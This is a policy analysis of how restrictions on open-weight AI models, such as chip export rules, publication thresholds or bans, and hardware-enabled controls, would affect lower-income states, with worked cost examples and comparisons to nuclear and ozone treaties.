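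The rule could affect the supply of open-weight models more than anything else the administration did in 2026, even though it does not mention them, because most new open models come from Chinese developers who need computing power. It will affect large models first. The licence requirement starts at a total processing performance of 12 million, which is about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A company using all of those chips at 40% of their maximum speed could train a model like Llama-3 8B in about four weeks. A model with 30 billion parameters, trained on as much text as Qwen3, would take about eight months. A new Kimi would take years, so Moonshot would need Chinese chips, a licence or a supplier willing to break the rule.

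## What restrictions would do to states that rely on open weights

The November chip rule may delay new Chinese models, but it can't affect the copies of Kimi K3 that people have already downloaded. The same is true of almost every restriction under discussion. A ministry that has saved a model can keep running it but could lose access to the next one, and how much that matters depends on how quickly the saved model goes out of date.

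### How a saved model loses value

No provider can alter or retire an open-weight model that a user already runs, and AISI counts this among the benefits of open weights. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) studied an online forum for people who run models themselves and found that reliability was one of their main reasons for choosing open models.

A saved model does become outdated. Meta trained Llama-3 8B, the base of Nigeria's model, on text that ends in March 2023, so the text doesn't cover Nigeria's decision to float the naira that June or the World Health Organization's recommendation of a second malaria vaccine that October. A ministry can fill such gaps without a new model by fine-tuning on recent documents or attaching the current guidelines to each question. Attaching guidelines makes each question take more hardware time, but this costs little on a small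 self-hosted model.

Flaws are harder to deal with. When someone finds a new way around an open-weight model's safeguards, its developer can only publish a corrected version, which the ministry then has to download and repeat its fine-tuning on. If a ban covered corrected versions, the ministry would have to repair the flaw itself.

The software that runs the model needs maintenance too. Lee and colleagues cite earlier research showing that users of Hugging Face move on whenever a better model appears, so models become obsolete quickly. Programmers then have less reason to keep an old model working in new versions of the software. A ministry could have to choose between running outdated software with known security holes and giving up its model. A halt to all new releases might slow this, since users would have nothing newer to move to.

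Models for cyber defence lose value fastest, because attackers' tools keep improving. Woodward and Rogoyski report a British government test in which the best public model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps of a simulated attack as the best one from 18 months earlier. Open models now trail closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capability. If open releases stopped today and closed models kept improving, that gap would grow to 16 to 19 months within a year. This would harm defenders only to the extent that attackers can use closed models, but some attackers already use them through ordinary commercial accounts.

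### Three users and four restrictions

In a hypothetical lower-income state, the health ministry answers patients' questions with an 8-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned in a local language and run on the ministry's own accelerator. A bank rents Kimi K3 from an American hosting company to read loan documents and check its software. The national cyber-defence team runs a large open model on a government server because it can't send its logs to a foreign company.

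Governments could restrict open weights in at least four ways:

- **A high threshold.** Developers may not publish new weights above a limit on size or training computation, like the one in China's draft.
- **A US-only limit.** American companies may not host, distribute or use Chinese models.
- **A joint halt.** The United States and China stop their developers from publishing anything more capable than today's best open model.
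- **A total ban.** Every country with a significant developer forbids publishing, hosting or distributing weights of any size.

The table shows what each user would lose, when, and what could replace it.

| Restriction | Health ministry | Bank | Cyber-defence team |
|---|---|---|---|
| High threshold | Nothing | Kimi K3's successors, from the next release. A closed service could replace them. | Better large models, within months. Closed models could replace them if the team gets access and can send them its data. |
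| US-only limit | New Qwen versions on American sites, at once. It could use an American model or a site elsewhere. | Its host, on the day the rule starts. It could move to a host outside the US. | New Chinese models on American sites, at once. It could download them elsewhere. |
| Joint halt | Nothing for some years, then better small models. Its own fine-tuning could make up part of the loss. | The same as under a threshold | The same as under a threshold, until the halt ends |
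| Total ban | New base models, at once. A closed service could replace them, but patients' data would go abroad. | Its host, at once. A closed service could replace it. | All future open models, at once. Nothing comparable exists for secret data. |

The bank has the most to lose on the first day but the least after a year, because its documents already go to an outside company and it can switch to a closed service once it has tested one. If only the US imposed limits, the bank could keep the same model by moving to a host in another country. But a bank that needs American partners for its dollar payments might drop Chinese models even if the law didn't require it to.

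A US-only limit would barely affect the ministry. Uganda's Sunflower has already moved from Qwen to Google's Gemma, and *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a Meta model small enough to run on a personal device. A few developers outside the US and China also publish weights. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes France's Mistral as the closest thing to a leading open-weight developer outside the two countries, and counts six national model projects built on its work, including projects in Denmark, Bulgaria and Poland.

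Under a total ban, the ministry's service would keep working at first, but when the ministry wanted a better base model a few years later, it would find none. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a fine-tuned national model costs less than $10 million, so even a poor state can hope to make a new one every few years, but only if somebody keeps publishing new weights to start from.

The cyber-defence team is the hardest to compensate, because it needs a current model it can run privately. It might also lose specialised tools of any size. China's draft rules would restrict exports of AI technology for finding software vulnerabilities and prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). Defenders also look for vulnerabilities, so they can fix them before attackers find them.

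### Why a high threshold spares small models

The models a lower-income state can host are far below the limits governments have proposed. The table applies the earlier rule of thumb for training computation.

| Model | Estimated training calculations | Distance below a limit of 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 7 × 10²³ | About 140 times |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 × 10²⁴ | About 30 times |
| A 30-billion-parameter model trained on as much text as Qwen3 | 6.5 × 10²⁴ | About 15 times |

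Even R1, which would need a shared national centre, is well under the limit. Kimi K3 may be under it too, because its training would reach 10²⁶ calculations only after about 160 trillion tokens, more than four times as many as Alibaba used for Qwen3. A limit on training computation alone could therefore fail to cover the model that set off this year's debate. China's draft also has a separate limit on parameters, which would still cover a model of that size.

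The draft also covers the world's ten most capable models, which DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) calls "top-ranked". A ranking is an odd measure of danger because it would always cover ten models, even if they were all harmless, and would exempt a dangerous model that ranked eleventh.

Whether small models stay exempt depends on what the threshold measures. Small models gain the abilities of larger ones over time, so a fixed size limit would still exempt them after some had become dangerous. A limit based on tested abilities, such as the risk-based tiers in *Beyond the Binary*, would track the danger better, but it might one day cover the 8-billion-parameter model that a ministry wants. Gomes regards the exemption of small models from the EU's strictest duties as a gap in the law, because people can remove their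 safeguards on ordinary computers. That gap also keeps the ministry's model legal and cheap. A government that wants both safety and access could test small models for a few severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons, and restrict only those that fail.

### Gomes's argument that restriction moves risk

In April 2026, Gomes argued that restricting open weights without offering a supervised alternative moves risk instead of reducing it. Most states cannot train a leading model, so open weights are one of their few routes to AI of their own. If governments close that route, people will still want the technology, so staff will use unapproved tools, ministries will rent from foreign clouds, and developers will turn to suppliers outside Western rules. Gomes expects these channels to be harder to supervise, so governments would know less about how people use AI, and risk would fall less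 than they had hoped.

Gomes accepts that licences and export controls can reduce real risks, especially from extreme capabilities. He claims only that displacement may cancel out this benefit.

The claim that poorer states depend on open weights holds for neglected languages and confidential data. It is much weaker for general assistants, because most people already use closed services.

There is evidence that people get around restrictions, but it concerns chips rather than weights. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, and *An Open Door*, from the American think tank CSIS, puts the number of chips smuggled into China in 2024 in the hundreds of thousands. Weights are far easier to copy than chips, so people would get around a ban on an already public model even more often. But smugglers could buy chips because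 Nvidia was selling them to some customers, whereas they would have to steal a model that its developer never published. The chip cases therefore support Gomes on weights that are already public but provide little evidence about future ones.

Gomes also cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the research company Gartner, in which 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. This shows that people ignore their employer's ban when the tool is still easy to access. It does not show what would happen if a government stopped a release, because the tool might then be unavailable. The figure also does not separate leaders who had evidence from those who only had suspicions.

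Whether displaced users become harder to supervise depends on where they go and who is supervising. Developers already can't see how their models are used on private servers. If a ban pushed a fraudster from a private copy of Llama to ChatGPT, OpenAI could detect the fraud and close the account. If it pushed a health ministry to ChatGPT, OpenAI would see patients' questions and the ministry would have less control over its own service. Supervision gets worse in the way Gomes fears only when people move to careless hosts or to old copies with the safeguards removed.

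Gomes's proposed remedies would also create problems for lower-income states. Subsidised, monitored cloud services would keep more activity visible, but they would make these states dependent on a foreign host again. Gomes prefers chips that can prove how they have been used, and that would slow down or stop if their licence expired. Such chips could give foreign governments a new way to cut a country off, so Gomes would require several parties to agree before anyone could disable them. Older chips and laptops that can run small models would remain outside the system for years.

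### Whether another supplier keeps publishing

How much risk moves elsewhere depends mostly on whether another capable developer keeps publishing open weights. Chinese developers would keep publishing them under a US-only limit, so the limit would mainly affect the American hosts and cautious banks that obeyed it.

Restrictions could also spread. Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* warns that bans invite retaliation. *Geopolitical Considerations*, an earlier assessment by the US government agency NTIA, raised the possibility that American restrictions on weights would prompt other states to restrict open systems too. If China retaliated by keeping its own models closed, Malawi and Senegal would lose their main source of new open weights because of a dispute between China and the United States.

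A joint halt leaves attackers far less to switch to. Developers in France, Switzerland or the Gulf could continue, but their models are weaker than the leading Chinese ones, so an attacker who switched to them would lose some ability. The halt would fail if one of these developers caught up, or if someone stole and published a closed model.

China's intentions are unclear. Webster notes that Xi Jinping called for openness in a July 2026 speech and, in his next point, for "security and controllability". On 23 July, China, the United States and the other APEC economies signed a statement supporting open-source AI with "strong security assurance", according to The News International's *US, China agree on open-source AI security at APEC* (2026). Both texts would be compatible with either continued releases or a permit system. In October, the weights of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 became public while China's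 draft controls were still open for comment.

Developers can also stop releasing open weights without a government order. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* quotes Meta's assessment that one of its models passed a "high risk" threshold before safeguards and was "not suitable for open sourcing" in its current form. Each such decision leaves fewer open models for users to switch to if a restriction cuts off the one they use, so a future restriction might shift less risk to other models than the same rule would today.

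Temporary restrictions can still be useful. Just Security argues that export controls may gain time but are unlikely to succeed once innovation has spread through open weights. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, is more hopeful and thinks controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Woodward and Rogoyski write that even an ultimately unsuccessful restriction "fails slowly". They mean this as a warning to states that lose access, but the delay would affect attackers too. A year's delay could give hospitals time to replace old software, but it would also deny the cyber-defence team better tools for that year.

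### A simple balance of harms

A restriction is worthwhile if it prevents more harm than it causes:

net gain = harm targeted − harm displaced − benefits lost − defences lost

The harm targeted is the additional harm that new open releases would make possible, beyond what people can already do with existing models. The harm displaced is the part of this that would happen anyway because attackers would switch to another model. The benefits and defences lost are those that honest users would still lack even with the best replacement.

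Nobody has measured these quantities for any lower-income state. The figures below, in millions of dollars a year for one country, are invented to show how the balance works.

| Illustrative case | Harm targeted | Harm displaced | Benefits lost | Defences lost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High threshold, all leading developers comply | 20 | 8 | 2 | 3 | +7 |
| High threshold, one leading developer keeps publishing | 20 | 19 | 1 | 2 | −2 |
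| Total ban, all developers comply | 25 | 10 | 17 | 3 | −5 |

Whether the threshold is worthwhile depends on how much of the harm moves elsewhere. If everyone complies, 40% of it does, and the rule would stop being worthwhile at 75%. If one leading developer keeps publishing weights, honest users can switch to that developer too, so they lose less. The net result is still negative because attackers switch more readily than banks and ministries, which have to consider contracts, auditors and laws.

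Whether the total ban does more good than harm depends on the benefits lost. Forbidding small models adds only 5 to the harm targeted, because people can commit most fraud with models they already have, but it raises the benefits lost from 2 to 17. The ban would come out ahead only if the benefits lost were below 12. That could be true of a country where good closed services already cover the local languages and few ministries host anything themselves.

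A small chance of disaster can outweigh all of this. Suppose new open models added a 1% chance each year of an epidemic costing the country $10 billion, an expected harm of $100 million a year. Even if 95% of that harm were displaced, the threshold would prevent another $5 million a year, and the case with one uncooperative developer would go from a net loss of $2 million to a net gain of $3 million. Someone who takes that risk seriously will support restrictions that look wasteful to someone who thinks mainly about fraud and hacking. The trial with 153 novices is too small, and its models too old, to settle which of them is right.

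The US Commerce Department made a similar comparison in January 2025, when it put export controls on closed weights but exempted open ones. It judged that the benefits of publishing open weights "currently outweigh the risks". The qualifier "currently" was sensible, because the harm that restrictions are meant to prevent grows with each generation of models. But the department was assessing American policy, and the balance of benefits and risks could be more or less favorable for Malawi.

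### Who pays for restrictions and who is exposed to misuse

Rules written by other governments would burden lower-income states. CSIS criticises the G7's AI principles for failing to treat the Global South as a partner in developing AI, and reports that developing countries fear a new "digital colonialism" if they can't adapt models to their own needs. Lower-income states also had little say in the APEC statement, since hardly any of the 21 economies that signed it are lower-income and none is African.

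The harm to these states would also be out of proportion to the risk they create. A ministry that uses a small model to answer questions about malaria adds almost nothing to the danger of a global cyberattack or epidemic. Under a total ban, it might lose the only kind of model that works in its patients' language, while a bank in New York would switch to a closed service within weeks. This is a strong argument for exempting small models, but a weaker one against restricting only models above a high threshold, which would take very little from the ministry.

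Fairness is also a reason to restrict open weights, because weakly defended states are easy targets. In 2022, the ransomware gang Conti disrupted Costa Rica's tax and customs systems, and the country declared a national emergency. Costa Rica was an upper-middle-income country with more money for security than most lower-income states have. The attack happened before ChatGPT was released, so it shows how much damage people could do without that kind of AI help.

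In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Murphy and Stone (2025) explain why AI could make such attacks more common. Many "trailing-edge organizations", their term for companies that run old software with few security staff, have escaped attack because skilled criminals are scarce and choose more profitable victims. Conti, for instance, had to advertise for well-trained staff. Woodward and Rogoyski apply the same reasoning to whole states.

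Suppose a district hospital would pay a ransom of $3,000 and an attack has a one-in-ten chance of success. The expected return is $300, which isn't worth a week of an expert's time, so a hospital this poor is an unlikely target. But AISI put the cost of one long simulated attack with GLM-5.2 at about $46. If a real attempt cost anything like that, attacking the hospital would become profitable, even after the criminal had paid for initial access and a way to collect the money.

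Giving the hospital the same open model might not offset the attacker's advantage. Murphy and Stone cite a study by Garfinkel and Dafoe, which found that extra investment tends to help the attacker when both sides invest little, and favours the defender only when they invest a lot. An attacker needs just one hole that the defender has missed, and a defender who has searched very little has missed most of them. The industry letter's claim that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' is therefore more convincing for Hugging Face, which has engineers to act on what a model finds, than for a hospital with no security staff.

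Releasing a model's weights, like restricting them, affects people who had no say in the decision. Moonshot did not consult Malawi's hospitals before it released Kimi K3, and the US government would not consult them before restricting it. A government that objects to foreign restrictions because it had no say in them has the same reason to object to risks that foreign developers create.

The hospital needs basic security work more urgently than access to any model. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the AI-assisted attacks seen so far exploited unpatched systems, default passwords and exposed services, and conclude that money spent on fixing these buys more protection than money spent on training models. Many organisations in rich countries neglect this work too. Murphy and Stone cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within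 two weeks, and only 40% used two-factor authentication. Delaying a dangerous release by six months would protect a hospital in Lilongwe only if somebody installed its missing updates in that time.

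## What an international agreement would have to offer

A six-month delay would help that hospital only if every leading developer waited, and no single government can make that happen. The United States can stop American companies from publishing weights, but Moonshot and Alibaba are subject to Chinese law. A lasting restriction therefore needs an agreement between countries. Lower-income states would lose access to future free models under such an agreement, so they have good reason to ask what they would get in exchange.

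### When joining is worthwhile

If the United States and China, the two main producers, agreed to stop publishing weights above some level of capability, each would have a reason to cheat, because whoever kept publishing would become the main supplier of large open models. Sharma (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that China gives weights away to sell the rest of the technology around them, much as Huawei did with telecom networks. A violation would be public, so other governments would probably notice it within hours, but nobody could reverse it. The agreement would therefore need a penalty that deters the first release, such as losing access to chips or markets.

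A lower-income state can compare such an agreement with having no agreement like this:

*p* × *A* + *R* > *W*

*A* is the yearly value of the access the producers promise, and *p* is the chance that they keep the promise. *R* is the value of the reduced risk, and *W* is the value of the future open weights the state would lose. *W* excludes models the state has already saved, because it keeps them either way.

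In the invented example used earlier to balance harms, a total ban that everyone obeys prevents $15 million of harm a year in one country and costs it $20 million in lost benefits and defences. The state should join only if the promised access adds more than $5 million a year. Suppose the producers offer services worth $8 million a year. A government that remembers June 2026 might see only a 50% chance that the services will stay available. It would then value the offer at $4 million and refuse. At 75%, it would value the offer at $6 million, which is enough to join.

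| Agreement (millions of dollars a year) | Reduced risk | Open weights lost | Access needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| High threshold, all leading developers comply | 12 | 5 | None |
| High threshold, one leading developer keeps publishing | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Total ban, all developers comply | 15 | 20 | 5 |

In the second row, a member state loses the full $5 million because it has promised not to use the remaining developer's models. A state that had not joined would lose only $3 million, as in the earlier balance.

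The inequality shows whether a state should want the agreement, but a small state doesn't decide whether there will be one. If both producers stop publishing, Malawi loses the large open models and benefits from the reduced risk whether or not it signs. The producers may therefore see little reason to offer it anything for signing. Malawi could offer to keep companies from hosting banned models on its territory, to report misuse and to test models in Chichewa. India could ask for much more, because it has a huge market and may one day produce leading models itself.

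The 1987 Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer shows how a large developing country can use this position. India and China stayed out at first because the substitutes cost more. In 1990 the richer members created a fund to pay developing countries' costs, with $160 million for three years and another $80 million if India and China joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Malawi and Senegal could not have got such terms alone, so on AI they would do better to bargain as a group.

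### The nuclear bargain

The usual model for an AI agreement is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. As Gomes summarises it, states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them, and in return the states that had them promised to pursue disarmament and share peaceful nuclear technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that members keep to peaceful uses. Its inspectors compare a country's records with the nuclear material they find, and use seals and cameras between visits. They schedule routine inspections according to the type of plant and the amount of material, and can ask for a special inspection if they don't have enough information.

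The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has probably helped to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, since only nine states have them. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Progress on the treaty's other promises, disarmament and sharing civilian nuclear technology, has been slower and less complete. The five recognised nuclear powers have dismantled most of their Cold War warheads, but none has disarmed. The IAEA has helped poorer members with radiotherapy, crop breeding and pest control, including a campaign in Senegal that released sterile tsetse flies to wipe out the local tsetse population. Nuclear power has spread much less, and Africa has only one working nuclear power station, in South Africa. In 2008, supplier countries opened civilian nuclear trade to India although it had never signed the treaty.

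Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons accepted a precise duty that inspectors could check, while the nuclear powers gave open-ended promises. Lower-income states negotiating an AI agreement could learn from this and ask for quantities and dates. The IAEA later created a more concrete guarantee, a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan that opened in 2019. Donors pledged about $150 million for the reserve, which holds up to 90 tonnes, roughly enough to fill one large reactor. A member state whose supplier cuts it off for political reasons can buy from the reserve if it meets the IAEA's conditions. An AI agreement could include a similar reserve of computing power and models for states that lose access to a closed service.

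The comparison with nuclear material fails once weights are public. An inspector can weigh uranium and notice that some is missing, but copying a model leaves the original in place. Inspectors can also tell power station fuel, which is usually enriched to about 5%, from weapons material, which needs about 90%, whereas the same copy of Kimi K3 can read loan documents or attack a company's network. Gomes accepts that published weights resemble encryption software more than centrifuges, and uses the IAEA only as an example of how an institution might work.

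The comparison is stronger before a model is released, because training a leading model takes thousands of chips that inspectors could count, housed in large data centres, mostly in two countries. But the treaty asked most of its members to forgo weapons they did not have, whereas an AI agreement would take away something that poorer states now get for free. Those states would need compensation to start on the same day as the restriction.

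### Five possible offers

The costs below assume, as earlier, $5.40 per million tokens for a large model and $3 an hour for an accelerator. They leave out most staff and administrative costs.

| Offer | Rough cost | How easily others could withdraw it | Who could run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed access to closed models | $6.5 million a year for each state | Easily, unless the producer's government is bound too | The developers, with a reserve under an international body |
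| Subsidised hosting of large open models | $1.7 million a year for each cluster of 64 accelerators | With difficulty, if there are several hosts | Development banks, paying hosts in different countries |
| Pooled regional computing | $26 million a year for 1,000 accelerators | Hard for installed chips, easy for new ones | A regional organisation or development bank |
| Continued release of models below a risk threshold | $14 million in computing for a new model with 30 billion parameters | Impossible for models already published | Developers, or a public consortium |
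| Shared testing in local languages | $100,000 for each model in 50 languages | Hard, since local teams do the work | Regional testing institutes |

**Guaranteed access.** The first figure pays for 100 billion tokens a month, or about 50 million exchanges. The same volume with Claude Haiku 5.5 would cost about $216,000 a year at the average of $0.18 per million tokens calculated earlier, so money is not the main obstacle. After the order of June 2026, a developer's promise alone would convince few governments. The producer's government would also have to agree to exempt hospitals and other public services from sudden orders, or at least to give a year's notice.

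A later government could withdraw from a treaty, so a reserve would make the promise of access more believable. Developers could deposit a model with an international body, which would run it in a third country if they or their governments cut off a member without good cause. They probably wouldn't deposit their newest model, because someone might steal it, but they might agree to hand over last year's. That model would be good enough to translate malaria leaflets, but not to defend a bank against cyberattacks. Neither the treaty nor the reserve would help a ministry that refuses to send patients' records abroad.

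Development banks could subsidise hosting by paying several companies to run the same large open model, so that a ministry could switch if one of them stopped. This would require new large models, which a threshold might prevent developers from publishing. Developers could instead give the weights to a few approved hosts with good security, filters and monitoring. A user such as a bank in Nairobi would then have a choice of suppliers, though each extra copy of the weights would increase the risk of theft.

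**Pooled computing.** Low and lower-middle-income economies had only about 5% of the world's capacity in co-location data centres, which rent space to many customers, in June 2025, according to World Bank figures in China Economic Net's *open-weight AI could give the Global South a second chance* (2026). If ten states shared 1,000 accelerators, each would pay about $2.6 million a year, and they could also share engineers. But ministries in neighbouring countries work the same hours, so a regional centre's computers would be idle at night more often than those of a worldwide hosting company. The members would also have to agree on a host country and trust it not to cut them off in a dispute.

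Southeast Asia already shares models in this way. Xinhua's *APEC meetings in Chengdu promotes AI development, cooperation* (2026) describes SEA-LION, a family of open-source models for the region's languages. SEA-LION powers a chatbot on a learning platform that the ASEAN Foundation runs with support from Google.org. A learner in Bangkok can use the chatbot without Thailand having paid for a separate model. African states could also begin with shared models, which cost less than a shared data centre.

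An agreement would have to ensure that small open-weight models continue to be released. Governments can promise not to ban these models, but they can't easily force companies to keep publishing them. If companies stopped, a public consortium could train a replacement, as Switzerland has done. The final training run for a model with 30 billion parameters, using as much text as Qwen3, would take about 4.6 million hours on H100 chips and cost around $14 million. Experiments and researchers would add a good deal more. A new base model every two years would still cost less than many single aid projects, and every lower-income state could use it. This would also preserve access to models that a health ministry can run on its own accelerator.

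**Shared testing.** An agreement could extend the joint tests of 2025, in which Kenya took part, to more countries and languages. Testing 1,000 answers in each of 50 languages would cost about $100,000 in reviewers' pay, if three native speakers each spent two minutes on every answer at $20 an hour. Testers would have to keep some prompts secret, or developers could train their models to pass. Testing is cheap and useful, but it doesn't replace a model that a state has lost, so it would be a poor reason on its own to sign.

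### Controls built into chips

Gomes proposes a different bargain, in which developers keep publishing weights and governments control the hardware that runs them. The proposal relies partly on FlexHEG ("flexible hardware-enabled guarantees"), a design in which a chip maker would put a small extra processor inside a tamper-proof enclosure on each accelerator. This processor would measure how the chip is used and sign a record that others can check. A verifier could combine records from many chips to confirm that a model took less than an agreed amount of computing to train, without seeing its weights or data.

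Gomes would start with three rules:

- Every large training run produces a signed record of the computing it used and the chips involved.
- The most capable models run only on approved installations, so that nobody can copy them freely.
- Chips report at regular intervals, and those that fail to report lose some of their abilities.

A government could renew the licence of an offline machine by physical delivery, so the system would not need a constant internet connection.

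The second rule would change what "open" means, because nobody could simply download a leading model and run it on any server, although Gomes writes that the rules do not restrict how people deploy models. That might still suit some states. A cyber-defence team could run a current model on its own premises and keep its logs private, which a closed service doesn't allow. A health ministry with a small model would notice no difference, because the rule's threshold is close to the level of today's leading models.

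Old hardware is the most immediate problem, because many of the chips in lower-income states will lack the extra processor for years. The controls would not apply to these chips, but the chips would also be unable to run any model that required approved hardware. Gomes points out that governments allowed years for phasing out leaded petrol and ozone-damaging chemicals, and argues that it is enough to control new production. Controlling new production works for leading models, which need new chips anyway, but not for small ones.

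Some processors can already run programs in a protected area and prove which program is running, but most of these are ordinary processors rather than accelerators. Gomes cites tests of DeepSeek models in which accelerators were on average 12 times as fast, so a ministry that used this protection on ordinary processors would get much slower answers.

Governments could also use the system for surveillance. Gomes cites a warning by the researcher Jai Vipra that governments could monitor and shut down computing they find inconvenient, and that such systems tend to acquire new uses. A president who wanted to silence a newspaper might ask for its servers' licence to be revoked. Another researcher, Lennart Heim, expects even allies to hesitate to buy chips with a remote off-switch.

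Gomes suggests other protections besides shared control over shutdowns, which is similar to requiring more than one person to arm some nuclear weapons. Independent auditors would check a public log of every decision, civil society groups would have seats on the oversight body, and the rules would expire unless members renewed them. Regional bodies such as the African Union would verify the chips' records, so that rich countries did not do all the work. These bodies could pool their experts, much as regional registries share out internet addresses.

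These protections depend on who holds the keys. If the United States, China and the African Union all had to agree, Washington could not alone switch off a hospital's server in Kigali, but any one of the three could also block action against a real attack. Requiring only two of them to agree would be faster, but would let the United States and China overrule the African Union. Nvidia and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC would also have to cooperate, and they have little reason to sell a chip that customers distrust. No government could offer these protections to Malawi next year, so for now they are a research programme that an agreement could fund.

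### What governments have asked for and offered

Governments have signed many texts about access to AI but promised very little about open weights. Of these texts, the declaration from the AI Impact Summit (2026) in New Delhi has the most signatories, including the United States, China, India, Kenya, Ethiopia and Senegal. Nigeria, Malawi and Uganda did not sign. The signatories "take note of" a voluntary charter on access to basic AI resources, and recognise a shared collection of testing tools called the Trusted AI Commons, which could hold safety tests in African languages. They support open-source AI applications "where appropriate", without mentioning models or weights. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) noted that the declaration contained no concrete commitments.

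Ministers from the Asia-Pacific group APEC came closer to the subject in Chengdu on 23 July, when they encouraged support for open-source models "that employ strong security assurance through development and deployment" (APEC, 2026). They also encouraged members to share AI knowledge and technology voluntarily, on terms that both sides accept. The next day, a statement from APEC's High-Level Forum on AI repeated the clause on open-source models (APEC, 2026).

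Neither statement defines "strong security assurance". Wei Sun, a Counterpoint analyst quoted by The News International, thinks the phrase helps hesitant governments to test and verify open models before using them. The text shows what both producers can accept, but not what poorer countries want, since Papua New Guinea is APEC's only lower-income member.

Their demands are clearer in the statements of BRICS, whose members include India, Egypt and Ethiopia. In July 2025 its leaders declared that all countries have the right to benefit from, develop and use AI, according to D’Auria, writing for BRICS Brasil. In September 2026 they asked for a larger role for developing countries in global decisions and called AI an immense opportunity for growth, according to Guangming Online's *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi* (2026). The Chinese text, Xinhua's *金砖国家领导人第十八次会晤新德里宣言（全文）*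 (2026), also condemns economic sanctions that violate international law, partly because such sanctions widen the digital divide. That complaint fits the June 2026 cut-off well. In October, members of BRICS parliaments backed equitable access to AI for the Global South, according to IANS's *BRICS meet backs agenda for sustainable growth, equitable access to AI* (2026).

African governments have asked mainly for the means to build their own AI. The African Union's Continental AI Strategy of 2024 prioritizes computing infrastructure, data and skills. The Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence, issued at a summit in Kigali in April 2025, proposes a $60 billion fund. Pooled computing would meet these requests better than guaranteed access to a foreign chatbot. Neither text includes a demand that foreign developers keep publishing weights, although Nigeria's and Uganda's models depend on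 it.

China has made the most direct offer on open models. At the BRICS summit, Xi Jinping promised to lead a BRICS open-source AI community, support cooperation on large language models, hold training courses and push for a shared cloud platform (Xinhua's *Highlights of Xi's remarks on BRICS cooperation* (2026)). China is also promoting a World AI Cooperation Organization as a forum for governance. But a month after Xi's speech, China's commerce ministry published its draft controls on exporting the largest models. An open-source community would be worth much more to Ethiopia if China also promised in writing to exempt small models from those controls.

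The United States has an AI export programme, under an executive order of July 2025, that helps groups of companies sell complete packages of chips, cloud services, models and applications abroad. The order does not require the models to be open, and buyers get no guarantee that their access won't be cut off later. The administration's AI Action Plan, from the same month, encourages American companies to publish open weights, but as a way to spread American technology. A lower-income state could use the two producers' rivalry to get better terms from each, as long as it avoids a package that works with only one country's models.

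The United Nations gives poorer states the most equal representation, but little power. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with the first meeting due in Geneva in July 2026. The Dialogue's listed topics include open AI models, but it can't make binding rules, and the panel isn't allowed to prescribe policy in its reports. The panel could still help by measuring how dangerous small models are, which any threshold would require. One of its co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio, addressed the Security Council on 23 September along with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face, according to *At the UN and in Washington, Leaders Clash on Approach to AI* (Hendrix, 2026).

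Britain wants to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact". *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026) lists the compact's subjects as human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The list does not include open weights, and disclosure would work badly for them because a developer doesn't know what happens on other people's servers. The G20 is still a promising place to raise the issue, because its members include the United States, China, India and the African Union.

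### Two producers or a wider treaty

An agreement between only the United States and China could limit large open models faster than a wider one. Their developers make nearly all of the leading models, and each government could check the other's compliance by watching what companies publish. An agreement would also answer one objection from American industry. *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models* (Chow, 2026) presents July's industry letter as a warning that restrictions would drive users to Chinese systems, which would be much less likely if China restricted its own developers too. Trump and Xi have not announced any such commitment, but the two countries have agreed on a narrow AI question before. In November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

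The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere shows both the strength and the weakness of this approach. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain settled the text in less than two weeks, after years of broader talks had failed, and more than 100 other states joined. France and China refused, and France continued testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. An AI agreement could also survive if a few weaker developers stayed out. But a single capable holdout would do far more damage than France or China did, because anyone can copy a published model, while testing a bomb does not give other states the weapon.

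Lower-income states have reason to distrust a deal between two producers. Both would earn more if ministries had to rent closed models, so they might set the threshold lower than safety requires. A wider treaty would give India and the African Union a say in the threshold, and could include a fund like the ozone treaty's. It would also leave fewer countries where a company could host forbidden models. The main drawback is delay, because negotiations among nearly 200 states usually take years and open models trail closed ones by only months. Gomes also cites research showing that nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors struggle to enforce agreements when the major powers are in conflict.

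The two approaches can follow one another. Gomes mentions a proposal by a researcher named Robinson for immediate talks between the United States and China, leading to an international AI agency under the United Nations by 2028. The producers could first reach an agreement on the largest models and then open it to other states, with a fund and access guarantees. Lower-income states would have the least influence in the first stage, when the producers set the threshold, so their priority at that stage should be a written exemption for small models that pass basic safety tests. In the invented example, this exemption cuts a state's yearly loss from $20 million to $5 million. The $15 million saved is almost twice the value of the $8 million in promised services, and it doesn't depend on anyone keeping a server running.
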